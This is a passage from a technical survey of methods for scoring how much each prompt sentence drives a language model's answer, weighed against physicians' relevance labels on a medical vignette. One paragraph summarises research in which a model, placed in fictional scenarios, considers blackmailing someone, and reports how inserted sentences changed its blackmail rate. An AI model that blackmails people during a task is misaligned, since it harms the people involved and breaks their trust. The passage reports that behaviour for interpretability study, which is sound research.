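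Bogdan and colleagues worried that, even without the filter, resampling importance might overestimate sentences that keep coming back in similar form, the opposite of the error in the S3 example. Apart from sampling noise, this can't happen if the restatements lead to the same distribution of answers as the original sentence, because including them then only brings the two distributions closer together. It can happen if similar-looking sentences lead to different answers, as two lines of arithmetic with different results might.

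The main experiment used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and ten difficult mathematics questions that it answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time. The team took one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning for each question, giving 20 chains that averaged 144 sentences each. They left out sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer, which they defined as the point where over 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

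They then grouped the sentences by function. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier steps, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranked calculations highest. One example shows why the rankings differ. The model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and it was heading for the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13 it began to convert the number to decimal, and the share of rollouts that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point misses the change, because the model had only started the calculation that would correct its mistake.

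The same categories ranked highest when the team repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same ten questions. This is some reassurance, but 20 chains of reasoning per model is a small sample, and all of them are mathematical. Two other measures, based on attention, correlated only weakly with resampling estimates of how strongly a sentence affects later ones (rank correlations of about 0.2). Counterfactual importance is also noisy when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ from the original, which is most likely when the preceding text makes the sentence almost inevitable.

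### Where do replacements for a prompt sentence come from?

When a model continues its own reasoning, it produces sentences it could plausibly have written there. But the model didn't write the vignette, so the experimenter has to choose a source for the replacements. The rest of the vignette also has to stay the same, whereas a rollout rewrites everything after the cut, so a replacement for S3 must fit the text on both sides.

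This decision can be written as a replacement distribution π, which specifies the sentences that may take the place of sᵢ and how often each one does:

score(sᵢ) = g(C) − average of g(C with t in place of sᵢ), for t drawn from π

Here g is the log-odds of the response, as before. Each choice of π asks a different question about the same sentence.

| Replacement for S3 | Question | Score of S3 |
|---|---|---|
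| Nothing (deletion) | Did the answer need this sentence, given the others? | 0 |
| A placeholder, such as underscores | Did the answer need it, if the model can see that something is hidden? | 0, if the model ignores the underscores |
| Sentences from an infilling model | How does this finding compare with what one would expect to read here? | 0.6 |
| Only the infilled sentences that differ in meaning | How does it compare with the other things that might have stood here? | 1.0 |
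| An edit that reverses the finding | Would the answer change if the finding were the opposite? | 1.0 |

An infilling model is a language model that fills a gap using the text before and after it. The last two rows agree only because all six of the differing sentences had the same meaning. If three of them had been about the patient's appetite instead and changed nothing, the average over the six would have been 0.5, while the reversal would still have scored 1.0.

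Infilling can give low scores to findings that physicians consider highly relevant. Given a long flight, sudden breathlessness and low oxygen, a good infilling model will often add a swollen calf, because such case descriptions often include one. The more typical a finding is, the more often the infilling model restates it, and the lower the finding's score when all replacements count. A physician may mark the same finding as highly relevant because it is typical. Plain resampling would then disagree with physicians most on textbook cases, even if the model being explained relied on the right findings.

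Reversing the finding avoids this, but some sentences, such as "a 58-year-old woman", have no clear opposite. A reversed finding can also contradict the rest of the case, for instance if a later sentence reports that an ultrasound found a clot in the right calf.

Handwritten replacements may also have less effect than natural ones. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using fictional scenarios in which a model considers blackmailing someone. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, some came from other models or from the same model in another context, and some were resampled from the model at that point. In 24.5% of cases, handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately after them, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. Handwritten sentences and those taken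 from other models or contexts changed the rate of blackmail only slightly, while some types of resampled sentence eliminated blackmail entirely.

This gap would probably be smaller for a vignette, because a model can ignore or overrule a sentence in its own reasoning but normally has to take the facts of a case as given. They also found that models often bring a removed idea back later in the reasoning, so they kept resampling until it stayed away before measuring its effect. This problem mostly disappears with a vignette, because the other sentences in the prompt are fixed and a removed finding remains only if one of them repeats it.

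### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) argue that the choice of replacement should depend on what the explanation is for. They mainly use underscores, which indicate that text is present but hidden. A model's own mask tokens gave comparable results.

Their method searches for a set of words or sentences instead of scoring each one. Masking the whole set must push some property of the output past a threshold, and masking only part of it must not. Because outputs vary from run to run, they generate ten responses to each altered prompt, or 100 when the property is rare, and have a separate classifier judge each response. For the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", removing the word "horrible" made GPT-2's stories positive on average, though many were still negative.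 A stricter threshold would have produced a different explanation or none.

In one of their case studies, the units were whole sentences. They took prompts that led two small models, Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B, to write negative stories, and looked for sentences that, when masked, brought the average sentiment back to neutral. The sets they found averaged just over two sentences, which suggests that masking one sentence at a time would often have missed the cause.

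This would help with the vignette. Suppose underscores have the same effect as deletion, and the explanation must bring the probability of "pulmonary embolism" below 0.8. The only qualifying set is then S2 and S3, the pair that leave-one-out missed. With a threshold of 0.9, S1 and S5 would form another set. But sets do not rank sentences, so a researcher would need a further rule, such as counting how often each sentence appears in a set, before comparing the results with physicians' labels.

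Goethals and colleagues also replaced sentences with paraphrases. For OLMo, paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered the average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, and paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. They suspect the paraphrasing model made the text more cheerful. Because a restatement can affect the output, the four sentences that restated the swelling would probably not all have scored exactly 0 with a real model.

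### Probabilistic attribution

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* leaves the choice of replacements to the model under study. It scores single tokens. For the token at position μ of a prompt P, the score is

A_μ = log p(R | P) − log Σₜ B(t) × p(R | P with t at position μ)

The sum covers every token t in the model's vocabulary, including the original. The weight B(t) is the model's own probability that t stands in that place, given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict only what comes next, so they don't output this probability directly, but Bayes' rule supplies it:

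B(t) ∝ p(t | text before) × p(text after | text before, t)

A token gets a large weight if it is likely after the earlier text and also makes the later text likely. The average includes the original token, so this score resembles the 0.6 in the S3 example more than the 1.0. It also averages probabilities before taking the logarithm. Applied to the ten sentences for S3, with equal weights, it would give log(0.982/0.964), or about 0.02.

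A negative score means that the response would have been more probable with other tokens in that position. In one test, a prompt about the Cassini space probe began with the word "Passage", and Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled reply. The second part of the word had a negative score, and the weights indicated "Sentence" as an alternative. The reply became coherent when "Sentence" replaced "Passage".

The team tested the method on eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and on seven prompts, without human labels. It beat or came close to five other methods on most faithfulness tests. The calculation takes hours of GPU time because the model has to evaluate every token in its vocabulary at every position. Evaluating every possible sentence is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens. Instead, an experimenter could approximate the formula by having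 the model write a few dozen candidate sentences to follow S2, then weighting each one by the probability the model gives to S4, S5 and the question coming after it.

### Cost, and the missing comparison with experts

Resampling a chain of 144 sentences 100 times each takes about 14,400 rollouts. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* says such methods take too much compute for large-scale use, and instead trains small probes to predict a sentence's importance from the model's internal activations. Scoring prompt sentences takes much less compute if the response stays fixed. Ten replacements for each of the vignette's five sentences take 50 forward passes, plus one for the original, though someone or something also has to write the replacements.

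A limited search of preprints found no study that resamples prompt sentences and compares the scores with expert labels. Hao and colleagues have collected labels that would suit such a study, but their instructions defined relevance in terms of deletion rather than resampling: physician trainees were told to call a sentence irrelevant if removing it would not affect anyone answering the question.

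## What do these scores assume, and where do the assumptions fail?

Nobody has a rule like the invented one for a real language model, so reading a score as "how much the model relied on this sentence" requires several assumptions about the model and the prompt. Some of these assumptions are doubtful for medical cases.

### Does a shortened case still read as a normal case?

Deletion scores assume that removing a sentence shows what the model would answer without that information. But writers of case histories often leave out normal findings, so a model trained on many case histories may take a missing oxygen level to be normal. Deleting S5 would then act much like replacing 89% with a normal reading. Leaving out a flight probably implies less, because many writers wouldn't mention travel either way. The scores of S2 and S5 may therefore rest on different comparisons, one with missing information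 and the other with a normal finding, and the experimenter doesn't know which comparison each score reflects.

Deletion can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text about John, then Charlie, then something that "he" does. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. In the vignette, deleting S1 removes the patient's age and sex along with her breathlessness, and the case opens with an unexplained "She". S1's score includes all these effects.

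An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the model's training data. In an example from *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), removing a word from "This movie is great" leaves the ungrammatical "This movie great", and a model may behave erratically on such text. Deleting whole sentences usually leaves grammatical text, so the problem should be milder, but it remains. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each of the vignette's five sentences, one mask in 32 on average deletes them all, and the model has to give a diagnosis without any information about the patient.

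Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when an experimenter removes words and a given model's output changes, the removal clearly caused the change. Their objection is that people expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence. Removing words can make the input unfamiliar to the model, and its output then also depends on accidents of training, such as the random numbers that initialised the network. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an experimenter then replaces a word with a mask token. The score depends on how the model reacts to the mask, which its training data never taught it to handle.

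One study tested how much the form of removal matters by training BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, two small models of the late 2010s, on two classification tasks with ten random seeds each. It then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five different ways. Accuracy fell least when the tokens were hidden from the attention mechanism or replaced with mask tokens. Cutting the tokens out, the equivalent of deleting sentences, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more on one task. Resampling, which fills the gaps with plausible words from another model, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. However, accuracy may be the wrong measure for resampling because the new words carry evidence of their own. A model that reads "terrible" where the text said "great" ought to change its answer.

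Hase and colleagues tried to make shortened inputs familiar to the models by training them on shortened inputs as well as complete ones. This raised accuracy on shortened inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on complete ones by 0.7 points on average. Removing the most important words also reduced the retrained models' confidence by up to 24 points less than it reduced the original models' confidence. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs can heavily influence tests that remove words. The evidence is not conclusive, because retraining also taught the models to give the right answer from fragments. Retraining also doesn't help a hospital that wants to explain the model it already uses.

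Modern language models were trained on far more fragments and truncated documents than BERT was, so they may handle a missing sentence better. The top-k drop and the LDS can't test this because they also rely on deletion. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, records the same criticism of deletion tests in general. Scoring each sentence by both deletion and replacement would be more informative, because it would show which scores stay similar under both.

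Researchers disagree about how to draw the replacements. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) describes one approach, which draws them to fit the remaining text, and an objection from causality theory that an intervention should break the link between the replacement and that text. The first approach, like an infilling model, would often bring back the swollen calf. If the link were broken, the description of the calf would come from an unrelated patient, and the calf would usually be healthy.

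### Was it the content or the edit?

A model may change its answer simply because the prompt changed. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 diagnostic cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, using only cases where the patient's gender was not clinically relevant. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped all the gender words, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased one random sentence, which changed a similar share of the tokens. The difference was not statistically significant, although the 14.9% alone would have looked like gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often, in 7.4% of cases after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference was significant, so gender seems to have had a small effect of its own.

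They then returned to MedPerturb, an earlier study that reported that changes of gender and style influence models more than they influence human experts. They used its 100 patient descriptions and its four edits, which swapped gender, removed gender, added words of doubt such as "maybe", or added expressive language such as "really" and exclamations. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient, for example whether the patient could manage at home. They compared each edit with a paraphrase of similar size on five measures of change, for a total of 120 comparisons. Only five were significant, all for expressive language on the smaller model.

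Matching the size of the edits was important. On the question about managing at home, paraphrases flipped 6% of the smaller model's answers when they changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they changed 60%. Running the same prompt repeatedly would have been too weak a comparison. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs did, but only 2 of those 14 showed significantly more change than paraphrasing did.

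The procedure does detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender words flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. In a test on short biographies, changing the subject from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5, although very few answers flipped. This is encouraging for attribution scores because they also use log-odds, which can reveal changes too small to alter the answer. The negative medical results are less certain because the sample of 100 patients was small and, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, paraphrasing clinical text can shift its meaning, which makes the effect of any edit harder to detect.

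They tested edits, not sentence deletions, but the same problem applies. In a real model, deleting the levothyroxine would almost certainly move the log-odds a little. Suppose deleting S4 lowers them by 0.3, and rewording S4 typically moves them by 0.3 in either direction. Then the score of 0.3 is not evidence that the model used the thyroid information. An experimenter could estimate this noise floor for each sentence and treat scores below it as ties.

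If larger edits cause larger changes, a long sentence will tend to score higher than an equally relevant short one. Physicians may also mark long sentences as relevant more often, since long sentences tend to contain more findings. Scores and labels could then agree partly because both depend on length.

### Findings that count only together

Fever and a new heart murmur each have many causes, but together they suggest endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. Suppose a model adds 3 to the log-odds of endocarditis if the case mentions both findings, and nothing if it mentions only one. Deleting the sentence that mentions either finding removes all 3 points, so each sentence has a leave-one-out score of 3. The two scores add up to 6, twice the sentences' combined effect. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses the same construction, with an effect of 1, to prove that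 leave-one-out scores need not add up to the total effect.

A linear fit without a penalty gives the fever and the murmur 1.5 each. When the fever is present, the murmur is also present in half of the masks, so the pair contributes 1.5 on average. When the fever is absent, the pair contributes nothing. But the flight and the calf also scored 1.5 each, although either was enough alone. The linear fit therefore can't distinguish findings that contribute only together from findings that can replace each other.

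Deleting both sentences together does distinguish them. With g for the log-odds, as before, the interaction between sentences a and b is

I(a, b) = g(C) − g(C without a) − g(C without b) + g(C without a and b)

| How the two findings work | Leave-one-out score of each | Linear weight of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add 3 only together | 3 | 1.5 | +3 |
| Either one adds the full 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −3 |
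| Each adds 1.5 independently | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Measuring every pair in a case of 20 sentences takes 190 more forward passes, which is practical for a short case. The LDS is less informative here because, over the four possible masks of the two sentences, the linear weights have the same LDS of 0.82 in both of the first two rows. That value shows there is a problem with the additive formula but doesn't identify the problem.

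These differences can change how well the scores agree with physicians. If a third finding adds 2 points by itself, leave-one-out ranks it below the fever and the murmur, while the linear fit ranks it above both. A physician who marks only the fever and the murmur as highly relevant would then agree with both of leave-one-out's top two findings but only one of the linear fit's, even though both methods describe the same model.

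### How many sentences matter?

ContextCite can work with few masks only if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the relevant sentences in news articles and Wikipedia pages. They also compared LASSO with ordinary regression on masks that weren't used to fit either one, using up to 1,000 examples of each kind of text. LASSO could be fit with fewer masks and still predict accurately, as one would expect if most sentences had little effect.

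None of this evidence comes from case histories, where attribution is probably less sparse. If 12 sentences matter instead of two, a text of the same length needs about six times as many masks, according to the theoretical result.

A short case can do without the assumption. If the effects of 20 sentences added up, 21 suitably chosen runs would determine all 20 weights and the intercept. But interactions between sentences break this additivity. They become noise in a linear fit, and with 32 masks some of that noise can end up in the weight of an unrelated sentence. Using 300 masks would reduce the error considerably, and for 20 sentences it would mean processing only slightly more text than 32 masks of an average TyDi QA article.

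LASSO can also produce ties in rankings. Suppose physicians mark eight sentences as relevant and LASSO gives only five sentences a weight above zero. The other three places in the top eight then go to sentences tied at zero, so the order in which the software lists them can affect the agreement with the physicians.

### One answer letter or a page of reasoning

If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter measures its decision quite directly. Many models now write out their reasoning first, so the result depends on which part of the response the experimenter scores.

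Suppose the reasoning includes the remark "She takes levothyroxine, which is not relevant here." Deleting S4 makes this remark very improbable, so if the experimenter scores the entire response, S4 gets a high score even though the remark dismisses it. Scoring only the final diagnosis, with the reasoning held fixed, can score S2 and S3 too low because the reasoning repeats them.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the influence through the reasoning instead. Their method, CAGE, has three steps:

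1. Use an existing attribution method to score each sentence the model wrote against everything that came before it, including the model's own earlier sentences.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest, so that the influences on each written sentence add up to 1.
3. Follow every path from the answer back to the prompt, multiply the influences along each path and add up the results.

Suppose the model writes the intermediate sentence "A flight and a swollen calf suggest a clot in the leg" and then gives its diagnosis. Half of the influence on the intermediate sentence comes from S2 and half from S3. The diagnosis gets 0.6 of its influence from the intermediate sentence, 0.2 from S1 and 0.2 from S5. S2 and S3 score 0 if we count only direct influence. If we also count influence through the intermediate sentence, each scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, more than S1 or S5.

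If the matrix A holds all the direct influences, this calculation is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths through one written sentence, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because a sentence can only influence later ones.

CAGE was tested on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of mathematics problems and measured coverage, the share of the original sentences whose attribution was between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For example, with a method that blanks out one sentence at a time, coverage for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.26 to 0.44. CAGE also scored better on every deletion test of faithfulness.

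Coverage was still below one half in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and the distractors were not very realistic. Equal shares also make more sense for arithmetic, where every number may be needed, than for a diagnosis. Setting negative scores to zero is a bigger problem in medicine, because a finding that counts against the diagnosis scores zero even though a physician may consider it highly relevant. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative values made the scores less faithful. They didn't compare CAGE with ContextCite or other surrogate models, and for a single-token answer CAGE gives the same result as the method it builds on.

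### When two runs disagree

Another option is to let the model redo its reasoning after each deletion and record its new answer. This captures influence that passes through the reasoning, but the answers vary from run to run even when the prompt stays the same. If a model gives the original diagnosis 70% of the time, an estimate from 20 runs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A sentence whose removal lowers the rate to 60% would be hard to tell from one whose removal has no effect.

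Naudot and colleagues worked out what this variation does to Shapley values. For a prompt with two sentences, a and b, and a measured result h for each subset, the values are

φ(a) = ½[h(a) − h(∅)] + ½[h(a, b) − h(b)]

φ(b) = ½[h(b) − h(∅)] + ½[h(a, b) − h(a)]

In the sum of the two Shapley values, h(a) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it should cancel. But if the experimenter runs the model separately each time and gets 0.8 and then 0.6, the sum is off by 0.1 and no longer equals the difference in h between the full and the empty prompt.

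The remedy is to run the model once on each subset, store the result and reuse it. The scores then add up exactly again, and ten sentences need 1,024 runs instead of 10,240. However, an unusual result affects every calculation that uses that subset, and the exact total can make the model seem more consistent than it is. Averaging several runs per subset makes the scores more stable, but they add up exactly only if the experimenter stores and reuses the averages instead of drawing new runs for each calculation.

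One experiment gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, lists of four to ten symptoms and asked for the likely disease. Each new answer was scored by how similar in meaning it was to the answer for the full list. Shapley values from stored results stayed consistently close to those from fresh runs, while the match for leave-one-out fluctuated with the number of symptoms. This is only an illustration, since it used one model and the reference was itself subject to random variation.

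Scoring a fixed response avoids this noise, but the response is just one of many the model could have written. In another run, the model might reach the same diagnosis from the low oxygen and never mention the calf. Before comparing scores with expert labels, an experimenter should therefore sample several responses to the same case and check whether the ranking of the sentences is stable across them.

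### Questions the model has seen before

A model may also have memorised the answer to an exam question. MedQA dates from 2020, so its cases may well be in later models' training data. If any four of a case's five sentences are enough for the model to recall the answer, deleting one changes almost nothing. The leave-one-out scores are then all close to zero, and their ranking depends on minor details of wording.

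The details that help a model recognise a question may not be the ones that matter medically. Many patients are breathless with low oxygen, but few are also 58 and taking levothyroxine. If a model had memorised the case, S4 might score higher than S5.

Log-odds can make such a ranking look more meaningful than it is. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9999 to 0.9995, the log-odds fall by 1.6. That is more than S1's score of 1 in the invented model, even though the answer is practically certain with or without the sentence. Reporting the probabilities alongside the scores would show this.

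A simple first check is to give the model the question and the answer options without the case. If it already gives the correct answer a high probability, the case has little influence to divide among its sentences. But this check misses a model that needs a few details to recognise the question. A stronger check is to rewrite the case so that the correct answer changes, for instance by removing the flight, making the calf normal and adding a fever and a cough with green sputum. A model that still answers "pulmonary embolism" is probably relying on memory. Cases written after the model's training ended avoid the problem, but physicians have to label them from scratch.

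## What do expert relevance labels measure, and how is a ranking compared with them?

A physician who labels the vignette has to know what "relevant" means, and researchers have put at least three different questions to their annotators:

- Which sentences does a reader need to reach the correct answer? Read strictly, perhaps none of the five. A physician who never heard about the calf would still suspect a clot in a woman who became breathless two days after a long flight.
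- Which sentences would be enough? S1, S3 and S5 might do, but so might S1, S2 and S5. Two physicians could pick different sets without disagreeing about the medicine.
- Which sentences support a given answer? For "pulmonary embolism", these are S1, S2, S3 and S5. For "pneumonia", they are probably just S1 and S5.

Which findings a reader needs, and which would be enough, depend on the correct answer. Experts can judge which findings support any answer, including a wrong one from the model, so support labels can still be compared with attribution scores when the model makes a mistake. A strict reading of "need" also gives no credit to findings that can replace each other, which is the same problem leave-one-out has.

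### Labels on medical text

For *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues hired 16 doctors to build a dataset called Evidence Inference. The doctors wrote and answered questions about trial reports, such as whether infliximab, an anti-inflammatory drug, raised, lowered or did not change period pain compared with a placebo. They also marked a snippet of the article that supported each answer. The dataset had 10,137 questions about 2,419 articles, and *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020) extended it to 12,616 questions about 3,346 articles.

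Expert relevance labels depend on the question as well as the article. For example, infliximab made no significant difference to period pain but was associated with a significant increase in painkiller use. A sentence that answers the question about pain may be irrelevant to the question about painkiller use, so attribution scores and labels have to refer to the same question.

A supporting snippet is enough to justify the answer, but the article may report the same result elsewhere. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven datasets with human rationales, which are passages that people marked as supporting an answer. For one of these datasets, Evidence Inference, they paid four medical professionals to mark all the supporting evidence in 125 documents. In the validation data, the original rationales covered 1.4% of the text, while the exhaustive ones covered 4.5% of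 the text in the articles that had them. Under the original labels, a method that found one of the other supporting passages would have counted as wrong.

ArchEHR-QA is closer to the vignette because it concerns individual patients. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course of Hospitalization*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) built its 134 cases by matching questions from a public health forum with the hospital notes of similar patients. They and a licensed clinician labelled each sentence of a note as essential, supplementary or not relevant to answering the question.

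One question asks why surgeons performed an emergency repair on a man's aorta. The first sentence of the note says he was transferred for emergency repair of a ruptured aneurysm, and the second says surgeons operated on the ruptured aneurysm immediately. Annotators labelled both sentences essential because the guidelines tell them to mark every sentence that contains the same critical information. Leave-one-out would probably score both near zero, since either sentence still explains the operation when the other is removed. The labels and scores would therefore differ even if the model interpreted the note exactly as a clinician does.

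Entrants in a 2026 competition based on this dataset had to produce two kinds of label. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes one subtask in which systems select the minimal set of sentences needed to answer the question, and another in which they receive a finished answer and identify the note sentences that support each part of it. The competition scored entries by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected sentences that experts had marked) and recall (the share of marked sentences that the system selected). In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 for both subtasks. Their system scored 62.9% on selecting the minimal set and 79.8% on identifying support for a given answer.

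The test sets were different, with 47 cases for the minimal set and 147 for support. But scores on the 20 development cases also differed (66.2% and 86.0%), so the gap probably isn't just due to the choice of cases. Part of it may come from the scoring, because the support task counts links between answer sentences and note sentences. Still, it makes sense that experts' choices are easier to predict once the answer is fixed.

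The word "minimal" also fits badly with the 2025 rule about repeated information. Arvan and colleagues told their models to call a sentence essential only if removing it would leave the answer unsupported. Read literally, this instruction excludes both sentences about the ruptured aneurysm, because if either is removed, the other still supports the answer.

### Do the marked passages matter to a model?

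Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested whether the passages people mark are the ones that drive a model's answer. They used six datasets, including film reviews, Wikipedia comments and reading comprehension questions, and calculated two quantities:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(marked passages only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(full text without the marked passages))

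Here p is the model's probability for the answer it chose when given the full text. Both quantities run from 0 to 1. Comprehensiveness measures whether the passages were necessary. It is similar to the top-k drop, except that people choose what to delete.

In the vignette, suppose experts mark S1, S3 and S5. Under the invented rule, those three sentences alone keep the log-odds at 4, so their sufficiency is 1. Deleting them leaves the flight and the levothyroxine, which give log-odds of 2. The probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.88, so comprehensiveness is 0.10. If the experts also mark the flight, comprehensiveness rises to 0.71. Experts can therefore mark a set of sentences that is medically sensible and fully sufficient, even though deleting it barely changes the model's probability.

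Carton and colleagues found that human rationales often scored poorly on these tests. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four types of model, comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models, logistic regression or a random forest. In one Wikipedia comment, the annotator marked only one of two insults. Removing it changed the probability of "personal attack" by 0.001, because the other insult remained.

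Sometimes the problem was the model rather than the labels. In one example, annotators marked "sits" and "laying down" as the evidence that two statements about a man on a couch contradict each other, but the model did not predict a contradiction from those words alone. The scores also depend on what the model predicts from an empty text, so the team proposed dividing comprehensiveness by the drop that results from removing all the text. In the vignette that drop is 0.71, which gives the three marked sentences a score of 0.14 out of 1.

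Some of the poor results came from feeding fragments to models trained on full texts. Training RoBERTa on the marked passages alone improved its accuracy on such passages for four of the six datasets. On three of those four, this model beat the one trained and tested on full texts. The marked passages evidently contained much of the necessary information. Hase and colleagues' retraining experiments a year later also suggested that unfamiliar inputs distort deletion tests.

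These models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to the language models of 2026. Incomplete labels are a problem for any model, though, and annotators following ArchEHR-QA's rule about repeated information would have marked the insult that was left unmarked.

Evidence is harder to label when it is the absence of something. When a Wikipedia comment contained no attack, annotators marked nothing. In *NLI4CT* (2023), a dataset of statements about clinical trial reports, experts were told to mark the whole section for a statement such as "clinical trial A does not have a placebo arm". Physicians also often reason from absent findings, so a study of patient cases needs a rule for labelling them.

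### How closely do experts agree?

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of sentences on which they agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each had given out the same number of labels at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two experts each mark 2 of 40 sentences as relevant, with one in common. They agree on 95% of the sentences, mostly because both left them unmarked, and kappa is 0.47. If they each mark 20 sentences, with 19 in common, raw agreement is still 95%, but kappa is 0.90. A kappa from a dataset with few relevant sentences therefore shouldn't be compared directly with one from a dataset with many.

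For six of the seven ERASER datasets, DeYoung and colleagues report kappas from 0.62 to 0.85, and the highest is based on only 24 documents. Some of these figures compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes the annotator's own vote, which inflates the agreement. Evidence Inference has no kappa because only one professional marked each document. The team expected high agreement given the annotators' expertise, but did not test it.

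Lehman and colleagues report how well their doctors agreed on the answers, but not on the passages. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two annotators. In a pilot, three doctors reached an alpha of 0.58, then 0.84 after feedback and a second look at the same questions, and 0.75 on new ones. Other doctors checked the passages and rejected 7.1% of them as unreasonable. Accepting a passage as reasonable is a weaker test of agreement than choosing the same one independently. The kappa of 0.83 in *NLI4CT* also measures agreement on the answers.

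In ArchEHR-QA, clinicians reviewed existing labels and changed those they disagreed with. One of the paper's authors with a medical degree then reviewed the result. Soni and Demner-Fushman report 77.1% agreement in the first review and 84.7% in the second, though their counts imply 76.9% and 83.3%. Because the reviewers could see the earlier labels, they may have agreed more often than they would have working independently.

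Most of the changes involved the essential label. In the two reviews, annotators downgraded sentences from essential at least 853 times, and the final dataset has only about 880 essential sentences. The annotators evidently found it hard to separate what an answer must use from what merely helps, and strict scoring relies on this distinction.

Disagreement among experts limits how closely any score can match their labels. Suppose experts share an underlying judgement of whether each sentence is relevant, and each expert's label independently differs from it 10% of the time. Two experts then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of sentences. A score that always matched the shared judgement would agree with a single expert on 90% of sentences and with the majority of three experts on about 97%.

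Agreement between two experts is therefore a useful benchmark, but a score can exceed it. In this example, a score that matches one expert on 85% of the sentences does better than a second expert would. A score can also correlate with an expert's ratings more strongly than a second expert's ratings do. If experts' ratings consist of a shared judgement plus independent noise, and two experts' ratings correlate at 0.6, a score can be expected to correlate with either expert's ratings at up to √0.6, or about 0.77.

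The limit assumes a score designed to predict the experts' relevance labels. A faithful attribution score can reach it only if the model weighs the sentences as the experts do.

### Scoring a ranking against labels

Suppose experts label the breathlessness (S1), the calf (S3) and the oxygen reading (S5) as highly relevant. They give the flight (S2) low relevance, because it raises the risk of a clot but isn't a sign of one, and they call the levothyroxine (S4) irrelevant. We can compare these labels with the leave-one-out scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the surrogate scores of 1, 1.5, 1.5, 0, 1 calculated earlier.

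Top-k overlap is the share of the k sentences people marked relevant that are also among the k highest-scoring sentences. Here k is 3. A random ranking of d sentences puts each sentence in its top k with probability k/d, so its average overlap is also k/d. With three relevant sentences out of five, that average is 60%.

Leave-one-out ranks S1 and S5 highest, and S2, S3 and S4 tie for third place with scores of zero. If the tie is broken at random, S3 takes third place one time in three, so the expected overlap is (2 + 1/3)/3, or 78%. The surrogate ranks S2 and S3 highest, followed by S1 or S5. Either way, two of its top three are relevant, so its overlap is 67%.

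We can learn very little from a single case of this size, because a random ranking of the five sentences places all three relevant ones in its top three 10% of the time and exactly two of them 60% of the time. The standard deviation of its overlap is 20 percentage points for one case and 2 points for the average over 100 such cases.

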